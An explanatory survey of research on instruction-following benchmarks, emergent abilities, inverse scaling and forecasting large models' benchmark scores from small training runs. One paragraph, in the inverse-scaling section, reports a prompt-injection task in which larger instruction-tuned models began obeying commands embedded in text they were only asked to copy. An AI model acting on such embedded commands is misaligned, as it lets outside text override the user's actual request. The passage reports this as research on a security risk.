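An instruction such as "summarise this article in three bullet points, without using the word 'crisis'" contains a task and two constraints. A model can write a good summary in four bullet points, or a useless one in three. Human preferences and ROUGE-L don't separate how well a model does the task from whether it follows the constraints, so researchers built separate tests for constraints that a program can check.

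The standard benchmark for instruction following is IFEval, from 2023. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes it as having about 500 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types. The constraints include writing exactly four paragraphs or using a given word at least three times. One common score, the instruction-level score, is the share of all constraints that a model meets. Another, the prompt-level score, is the share of prompts in which it meets every constraint. A model that meets all three constraints in one prompt and two of three in another scores 83% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

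Neither score measures the quality of the answer. *LiveBench* (2024) makes the test more like ordinary work by asking the model to summarise, simplify or paraphrase a newspaper article, or turn it into a story. It keeps only the 16 of the 25 constraint types that reflect real use, but it still scores only whether the answer meets the constraints.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models simple Python problems with one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length. As they added rules, the share of programs that worked stayed about the same, while the share that followed every rule fell. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to the maximum line length 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 97% and 2%.

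They also found that DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B differ greatly in how well they obey constraints, although the three have similar scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU. An accurate forecast of a model's MMLU score would therefore be of little use for predicting how many constraints it can handle.

Scores also depend on the scoring method. With five constraints per prompt, a checking program counted 57% of answers as meeting them all, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, counted 82%. The gap tended to widen as constraints were added, so a developer who relies on a model as judge could miss much of the decline in compliance.

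### How much tuning data

Small models can do well on IFEval with the right data. Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DecIF*, had a larger model write instructions with constraints, split each one into separate requirements, and discard any answer that missed one. They then tuned two base models with 8 billion parameters each on this data and on existing datasets. The table gives prompt-level scores on IFEval:

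| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 10,000 | 39.0% | 49.9% |
| DecIF | 10,000 | 71.0% | 76.9% |
| DecIF | 30,000 | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| UltraIF, another set of generated instructions | 181,000 | 64.1% | 68.0% |

Better data raised the scores by 27 to 32 points, while tripling the amount of that data added about one point. On the *LiveBench* instructions, the larger DecIF set raised Llama's score by 3.8 points but lowered Qwen's by 1.3. The base model also mattered, since Qwen scored higher than Llama on every dataset even though the two have about the same number of parameters.

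This plateau resembles the one Wang and colleagues found at 64 examples per task. In both cases, more data of the same kind added little. Wang and colleagues also found that new kinds of task can still help, and so did Longpre and colleagues.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, tried to turn this into a formula. They arranged two million instructions on a map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. A dataset's coverage, S, is the number of squares in which it has more than one instruction. Its depth, R, is based on how much a model's loss on its examples falls with tuning and how many skills each example requires, compared with other examples in the same part of the map. They then fitted the loss L on unseen instructions:

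$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log R + \beta_2 \log S$$

Both β₁ and β₂ were negative, so wider coverage and greater depth were associated with a lower loss. Together, coverage and depth accounted for over 70% of the variation in loss between 36 tuning datasets. The formula explains why the number of examples is a poor guide, but it doesn't forecast instruction following. The test instructions came from the same pool as the tuning data, which favours broad samples of that pool. The formula also predicts only loss, and a model with a low loss may still fail to follow an instruction such as writing exactly four paragraphs.

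### Many instructions at once

Companies often give a model dozens of standing rules, far more than the one to three in IFEval. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks a model for a business report that includes up to 500 specified keywords. Of the 20 models tested, from seven providers, the best included 68% of the keywords when there were 500.

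That result is already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test on 2026 models, which can handle about ten times as many instructions. However, including a keyword is an easy instruction to follow, and each keyword is scored separately in IFScale's accuracy measure.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used a stricter measure on recent models. Each had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often a model followed every rule:

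| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The larger Qwen model scored 14 points higher than the smaller one with 10 rules, but their scores were almost equal with 40. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the larger model has only 30% more parameters. Both models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which probably lowered their scores. In tests by Harada and colleagues, reasoning models followed multiple instructions better than comparable models without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 went through the instructions one by one before answering.

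Part of the fall to zero would happen even if adding rules made no single rule harder to follow. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of 10 rules 60% of the time and all of 80 rules less than 2% of the time. But the scores fell faster than this effect can explain. If every group of ten rules were as hard as the first, Claude Sonnet 5 would have followed all 80 about 60% of the time. Rules evidently get harder to follow when there are more of them. The rules in this test may also interfere with each other directly, since more required words have to fit into an essay of limited length.

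Harada and colleagues measured this interference on prompts with up to ten constraints. They estimated how often a model would follow all ten by multiplying the success rates for the individual constraints. The estimate was off by 34 percentage points on average when those rates came from testing each constraint alone, and by two points when they came from testing each one among nine others. Each constraint was harder to follow when the others were present, but failures on different constraints in the same prompt were close to independent.

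The layout of the prompt can matter too. Eliav put the rules in either the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. Gemini also did 18 points worse when 40 rules were written as prose rather than in plain lines, while the other four models barely changed.

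### Tested forecasts

Harada and colleagues have published and tested a forecast of instruction following, but it runs from fewer instructions to more and not from smaller models to larger ones. They used logistic regression, which here takes the form:

$$\ln\frac{p(n)}{1-p(n)} = a + bn$$

Here p(n) is the probability that a model follows all n instructions, and a and b are constants fitted to its test results. Since b is negative, each extra instruction reduces the odds of following them all by the same factor. For example, suppose the odds are 9 to 1 with one instruction, and each further instruction multiplies them by 0.7. The chance of following every instruction then falls from 90% with one instruction to 27% with ten.

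They tested this on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. When they predicted success with ten instructions from results for up to five, they were off by 15 percentage points on average. The error fell to nine points with results for up to seven instructions, and to three with up to nine. About 500 test prompts were enough for a stable estimate. A company could use this method to decide how many rules to give a model it already has, as long as it doesn't extrapolate far and its rules resemble those in the test.

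Wang and colleagues found a regular trend with size, but they tested all five sizes and didn't use the smaller ones to predict the largest, so their result doesn't show whether instruction following can be predicted before a model is trained. In the DecIF results, two models with 8 billion parameters, each tuned on 10,000 examples, scored 39% and 77% on exact constraints, which suggests how large the errors in such a prediction could be. To make a forecast from small models useful, a developer would have to tune all of them with the recipe planned for the large one, and fix the instructions, prompt format and scoring rule in advance.

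## Are sudden jumps in ability real?

GPT-3's arithmetic and FLAN's instruction tuning both seemed to start working only above a certain model size. In 2022 Jason Wei, who had led the FLAN experiments, and his co-authors collected dozens of similar cases and called them emergent abilities. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't predict them by testing small models. Later experiments showed that some of the jumps come from how researchers score answers, while others remain under finer scoring.

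### The evidence for jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models therefore could not have predicted it. Accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of scales and then rises well above it.

Many of their examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. On its arithmetic test, GPT-3 stayed close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Unscrambling the letters of a word, converting phonetic symbols and answering questions in Persian took off at about the same scale. The table gives the training compute at which models first scored above chance on some few-shot tasks, from BIG-bench and elsewhere:

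| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Relating words such as compass directions to a grid drawn in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
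| WiC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds differ by a factor of almost 200 in compute, and nothing about the tasks makes the order obvious.

A flat scaling curve can be misleading, because performance may still improve at larger sizes. On the WiC benchmark, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its design, in which the model reads text only from left to right. PaLM has the same kind of design, but scaling it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters was enough to bring it above chance.

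Wei, Tay and colleagues thought that better training data might lower the threshold for an ability, as better tuning data did for instruction following. They also noticed that on six BIG-bench tasks where the score jumped, the loss on the correct answer had been improving all along, even in models that scored no better than chance. This observation became central to the dispute.

### All-or-nothing scoring

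Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
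|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model family that improves steadily on single tokens therefore seems to go from nearly useless to nearly perfect. In general, for a model with N parameters and an answer of L tokens:

$$\text{accuracy}(N)\approx p(N)^{L}=e^{-L\times \text{loss}(N)}$$

Even if the average loss per answer token falls along a smooth power law, accuracy stays near zero until that loss times the number of tokens in the answer falls to about 2 or 3. Accuracy then climbs quickly. For longer answers, it starts to climb later.

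Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four versions of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as model size increased, but when they instead counted how many digits they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero, as the formula predicts. A model with a 50% chance of getting each token right would get about one ten-token answer in 1,000 right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 200 questions.

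Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the BIG-bench jumps that Jason Wei had listed by hand and found that over 92% of them occurred under two of the 39 scoring rules they examined. One rule gives a point only if the output matches the correct text exactly. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If the correct option's probability rises from 30% to 35% while a rival's falls from 35% to 30%, the score goes from zero to one. The 92% would be stronger evidence if they had also reported how many of all BIG-bench results use these two rules, since a common rule would account for many jumps anyway.

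Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, a task with no known jumps, and counted an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the score based on this cutoff jumped. This shows that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular one. They said explicitly that they were not ruling out real emergent abilities.

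All-or-nothing scoring is right for many purposes. A program with one wrong token, for example, may not run. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth accuracy curves on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from below 10% to almost 100% looks modest. A user who needs correct sums would still call that rise a jump.

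Partial credit is more useful for forecasting because it shows improvement before the model gets whole answers right. Forecasting is still hard, though, because small errors in predicted per-token accuracy compound over a whole answer. If a developer predicts 97% accuracy per token and the model reaches 95%, the forecast for a ten-token answer is 74% and the result is 60%, so a two-point error becomes a 14-point error.

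### Jumps under smooth measures

Some jumps remain when the scoring gives partial credit. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets, many of them repeatedly during training, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if both had reached the same loss.

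On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

A threshold in loss would explain why the size at which an ability appears varies, since a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training data. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that a model with 32 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 56 billion tokens, and one with 1.5 billion parameters after about 650 billion. These estimates are rough because the formula's constants come from other training data. If the two models were compared after 100 billion tokens, only the larger would have reached that loss, which would suggest that the ability needs a large model.

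Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The probability began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in LaMDA's performance disappeared when they used this score.

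The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues showed that it can improve without any gain in ability. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average on four-option questions where A is correct a quarter of the time. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, yet neither model bases its answers on the question. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and none of their models scored below that before the threshold. They believe that the same holds for LaMDA, and that only its largest version beat uniform guessing on the tasks in question, but they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the scores.

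This is good evidence that finer scoring doesn't remove every jump, but Du and colleagues applied smooth measures only to MMLU and C-Eval, both multiple-choice exams. The models may simply have needed to learn to answer with a letter, although scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, rose from the start. The figure of 2.2 also holds only for their text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

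Berti and colleagues describe further evidence for and against sudden jumps. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Models began to learn them above a critical share or a critical model size, and the change was visible in the loss itself. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence about single model families, because if each family jumps at a different size, the average over hundreds of families will look gradual.

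### The same model trained many times

Scaling curves usually have one model at each size, because training several would cost too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues used small models so that they could train hundreds. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

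One task was adding numbers of up to 40 digits after training on numbers of up to 35. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually. But the most common score jumped, as did many curves drawn from one run per size.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that successful runs score 80% and failed runs 5%:

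| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | What one run shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 12.5% | 5% or 80% |
| Second | 30% | 27.5% | 5% or 80% |
| Third | 60% | 50% | 5% or 80% |
| Largest | 90% | 72.5% | 5% or 80% |

A developer who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump and a 25% chance of seeing at least one model do worse than a smaller one. Another developer using the same recipe could see the jump at a different size.

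Zhao and colleagues found the same split with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. They also found a real minimum size, since models with a single layer never managed the longer additions, however wide they were. The successful group appeared abruptly at three layers, though most three-layer runs still failed. An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which a typical run acquires it.

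The researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MMLU. They reset part of the network at random, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they couldn't handle the format. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored about 25% or more. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the 10% mixture was enough for every copy to reach that level. Since guessing gives a score of 25%, the split was mainly between copies that had learned to give a valid answer and copies that hadn't.

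The overall training loss of the 80 copies varied smoothly around one value, without the same split. This is a problem for forecasting an ability from loss alone, which the results of Du and colleagues suggest is possible. Two runs with nearly the same loss may differ in whether they have the ability. Nobody has shown how often this happens in full-scale pretraining, because finding out would take many full-scale runs.

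### Few-shot learning in disguise

Lu and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2023. They suspected that many emergent abilities were really few-shot learning, since most of the tests put examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tests knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tests the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that scale improves a model's memory, command of language and use of examples, but doesn't give it a separate ability to reason.

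Their result is a good reason not to treat every high score as a new skill. But developers would still have to predict when a model will use examples well enough for a given task, and that ability also grows unevenly with size. The result also doesn't fit every case, since the largest GPT-3 could do most two-digit additions without examples. And it is about older models. DeepSeek's R1 did worse with examples in the prompt, so its abilities are very unlikely to depend on them.

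### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A score can also fall as models grow. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks where this happens. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, including some models that entrants couldn't use. Of 99 entries, 11 won the lowest prize of $5,000, and none met the criteria for a larger one. People agreed with the intended answers to these tasks at least 98% of the time.

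| Task | What the model has to do | What misled larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", as instructed | The familiar ending, "fonder" |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after the prompt has set π to 462 | The usual value of π |
| NeQA | Say what a beagle is not | The easier question of what a beagle is |
| Modus Tollens | Accept that John has no pet, given that any pet of his would be a dog and he has no dog | A mistake that people often make too |
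| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost |

In Hindsight Neglect, for instance, someone might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10. The bet loses $89 on average, so it is a bad bet even if the person wins. The examples in the prompt are all correct, but they also fit the simpler rule that a bet was good if it paid off.

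McKenzie and colleagues suggested that many of these tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Larger models can do the easier one, so they consistently give the wrong answer. If this is right, even larger models might learn to do the real task, and performance would improve again.

On some tasks, scores that fall as models grow rise again in still larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on 11 tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The largest PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in that contest. Scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, including Redefine, and rose throughout on one. A prediction that the decline would continue would therefore have been wrong on seven tasks. Some of the recoveries were slight, and on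 NeQA and Modus Tollens the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four tasks, so the trend depended on the form of the question as well as on scale.

OpenAI's technical report showed that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, and McKenzie and colleagues found it nearly perfect on Modus Tollens. On Memo Trap, however, it scored below chance and lower than any version of GPT-3. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes Hindsight Neglect tests of more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Most of these models were close to perfect however long they reasoned before answering. But the paper also introduces new tasks on which longer reasoning made models worse, so performance can decline with the compute a model uses to answer as well as with its size.

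Prompt Injection, another prize-winning task, showed the opposite pattern. A model has to copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying any command inside it. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, as they learned to copy, and then got worse because they began to follow the commands. Some of the worst results came from large models tuned to be helpful or to follow instructions. A developer who had tested only small models would have forecast steady improvement on this task, which matters for security.

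Random seeds may explain some of these reversals. Zhao and colleagues studied a counting task in which average accuracy fell over part of the range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. With only one model at each size, researchers can't tell such a dip from a real loss of ability.

### Definitions and forecasts

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues reserve it for sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, so GPT-3's four-digit addition doesn't qualify, because its errors per digit fall smoothly as the model gets larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues accept the same accuracy figures but call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so the addition can still count.

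Accuracy curves are almost irrelevant under other definitions of emergence. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) calls a property emergent if a system has it but its parts do not. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single molecule. He notes that nobody has shown abruptness or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for emergence in this sense. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whom Berti and colleagues follow, require a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. Induction heads would be a natural candidate. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model doesn't need to choose between these definitions.

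The disagreements that matter for forecasting are about what to measure in small models, and the answer may well differ from task to task. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, accuracy per token will improve long before whole answers are correct. But if Du and colleagues are right about exam questions, the answers show no such early improvement, and a developer can learn the critical loss only from a model that has already passed it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a forecast should give a probability of success, since even a perfect prediction of loss could leave the outcome of a single run uncertain.

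None of these experiments predicted a jump before it happened. Schaeffer and colleagues explained curves others had already plotted, and Wei, Tay and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't use the smooth loss on their six BIG-bench tasks to predict the scale at which scores would rise. A proper test would be to measure small models, publish the scale at which accuracy should rise sharply, and only then train the larger model.

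## How well do small training runs forecast a large model's scores?

Researchers can often forecast a large model's benchmark scores from much smaller training runs, with an average error of two to four percentage points. These forecasts work best on tasks where the small models already do better than guessing. But in nearly every published case, the researchers fitted their formulas when the large model's scores were already available.

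### The two-step method

Since the loss on the correct answers usually changes more evenly with scale than accuracy does, the standard method predicts that loss first and then converts it into accuracy:

1. Train a "ladder" of small models at several sizes, with the architecture and data planned for the large one.
2. Measure each model's task loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a correct answer, divided by the answer's length and averaged over the benchmark.
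3. Fit a scaling law that relates task loss to training compute, or to parameters and tokens separately.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates accuracy to task loss.
5. Put the large model's planned compute into the scaling law, then put the resulting loss into the S-shaped curve.

Unlike pretraining loss, task loss covers only the words of the correct answer. In HellaSwag, for example, a model must choose the most likely continuation of a short scene. In one question, a woman is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and in the correct ending she gets it wet before it runs off again. Only the tokens of that ending count towards task loss. The model gets the question right if that ending has a lower loss than the three wrong ones, so accuracy also depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong endings.

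The curve is S-shaped because a model with high task loss can only guess, and one with very low loss gets nearly everything right. In between, accuracy rises steeply as loss falls.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that a developer has trained a ladder of small models and fitted these two formulas to a test with four options per question:

$$\text{loss}=0.4+1.2\left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.15}$$

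$$\text{accuracy}=0.25+\frac{0.75}{1+e^{6(\text{loss}-0.9)}}$$

The numbers are invented. In the first formula, 0.4 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the rest of the loss by 0.71. In the second, 0.25 is the score from guessing, accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect when the loss is 0.9, and 6 sets how steep the curve is.

| Training compute (operations) | Task loss | Accuracy |
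|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.60 | 26% |
| 10²¹ | 1.25 | 33% |
| 10²² | 1.00 | 51% |
| 10²³ | 0.83 | 71% |

If the small training runs stop at 10²¹ operations, the developer has seen scores only up to 33%. Extending the last gain of seven points per tenfold increase in compute in a straight line would give 47% at 10²³ operations, while the two-step method gives 71%.

The accuracy forecast is sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. If the true loss at 10²³ is 0.03 higher than predicted, accuracy will be 67% rather than 71%. An exponent of 0.14 instead of 0.15 is enough to cause that error in loss. At 10²⁰, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error would change accuracy by only 0.2 points. A method can therefore predict small models' accuracy closely and still be several points off on the large one.

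The second formula is also uncertain. A series of small training runs that ends at a loss of 1.25 covers only the bottom of the S-shaped curve, so the developer has to assume where the curve steepens and how high it goes.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The GPT-4 forecast of 2023 didn't use a separate loss step. For a group P of programming problems from HumanEval, OpenAI fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

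The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that produce a working program, and the formula averages its logarithm over the group. This gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary average does. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. A single problem that a model never solves would make the average of the logarithms infinite, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

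The published forecast is therefore for groups of problems and doesn't directly predict GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67.0% with no examples in the prompt. OpenAI gave no figure for the forecast's error.

A year later, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a two-step forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations each. For each compute budget it found the best model size, then fitted a line relating the loss on correct answers to compute. The forecast was for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run.

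To predict accuracy from loss, Meta used its older Llama 2 models as well as the small ones. The largest Llama 2 model was trained with about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so Meta didn't have to extrapolate the S-shaped curve nearly as far as the loss line. The older models used a different data mix and tokenizer, but the forecast was still only slightly below the actual score. Meta published no figure for the error and showed the result for only this benchmark. Most developers could not copy the method exactly, since it requires an earlier family of fairly large models.

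### The OLMo ladder

The first detailed test on many separate tasks used OLMo 2, a family of open models. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. These came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

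Training all the ladder models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models combined. The target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

Both target models were trained on far more text per parameter than is optimal for their compute, as developers often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A large model trained briefly can use the same compute as a small one trained for a long time, so Bhagia and colleagues predicted task loss from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, rather than from compute alone. Their equation had the same form as the one Hoffmann and colleagues had used for pretraining loss.

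They fitted the S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, copies of the models saved during training. They smoothed the scores, dropped the first tenth of each run and added an artificial point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. This point helps set the top of the curve when the small models do badly.

The forecasts for both targets were within two points of the actual score on four of the eight tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag, a test of everyday physics, and a test of social situations. Over all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, at about 17% below the actual score, so a model that scored 60% would have had a forecast of about 50%.

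They also measured each step separately. The table gives errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as a share of the true value:

| Task | Predicting task loss | Predicting accuracy from the true loss | Whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

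On ARC Challenge the two errors added up. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they largely cancelled, so an accurate final number there doesn't mean that either formula was right. (Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and another test, Winogrande, out of their main eight because the results were noisy.)

To judge in advance which forecasts to trust, Bhagia and colleagues suggest measuring how much the task loss of the largest ladder model fluctuates over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error. Without Winogrande, their published figures give a correlation of only about 0.3, so the fluctuation is a rough warning sign at best.

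They reused the same ladder for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, which used more than 200 times as much compute as the whole ladder. The errors grew, but they still tended to be smaller on the less noisy tasks.

### A single formula for accuracy

The two-step method lets an error in the first formula feed into the second. Krajewski and colleagues, whose twelve-benchmark test had an average error of two points, predicted accuracy from compute directly:

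$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve by itself. Suppose a model gets 20% of problems right after 10²¹ operations and a model with ten times the compute gets 40%. The negative logarithm of the score falls from 1.61 to 0.92, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.57. At that rate, the score would be 6% at 10²⁰ operations, 59% at 10²³ and 74% at 10²⁴. The formula resembles OpenAI's, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms, so it still works when a few problems go unsolved.

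Krajewski and colleagues also ran both methods on the same set of models. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step method with an S-shaped curve was off by 4.7. The two-step curve could fit the smaller models' scores more closely and still predict the larger models' scores less accurately, which is a good reason not to choose a forecasting method by how well it fits existing data.

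Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, their average error was over 30 points. The formula may explain part of this difference, but how far each group extrapolated probably matters too. Krajewski and colleagues fitted runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, three times the compute of the largest OLMo ladder model, and predicted models with at most 6.7 times that compute. Their results make the direct formula the better choice for a short extrapolation but don't show that it would work over a factor of 100 or more.

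The basic formula applies to models trained with 20 tokens per parameter. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replaced the single term with separate terms for parameters and tokens, and the average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. Another version, which predicts how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds, was off by 2.8 points on HumanEval.

A change in training data can invalidate any of these fits. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on ordinary web text instead of a mix that included code and mathematics, their models did no better than chance on the code and mathematics tests, but scores on eight other benchmarks still followed the formula well.

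### A neural network that extends the curve

All these methods assume that accuracy follows a particular curve, but some scores level off and others fall as models grow. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. They trained it on 144 public training runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each with scores on 66 tasks.

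NeuNeu uses the accuracies measured during the first 20% of a training run to predict those in the remaining 80%. It also uses the probability that the language model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. These probabilities show differences that the usual average loss hides, since two models with the same average can predict different words poorly.

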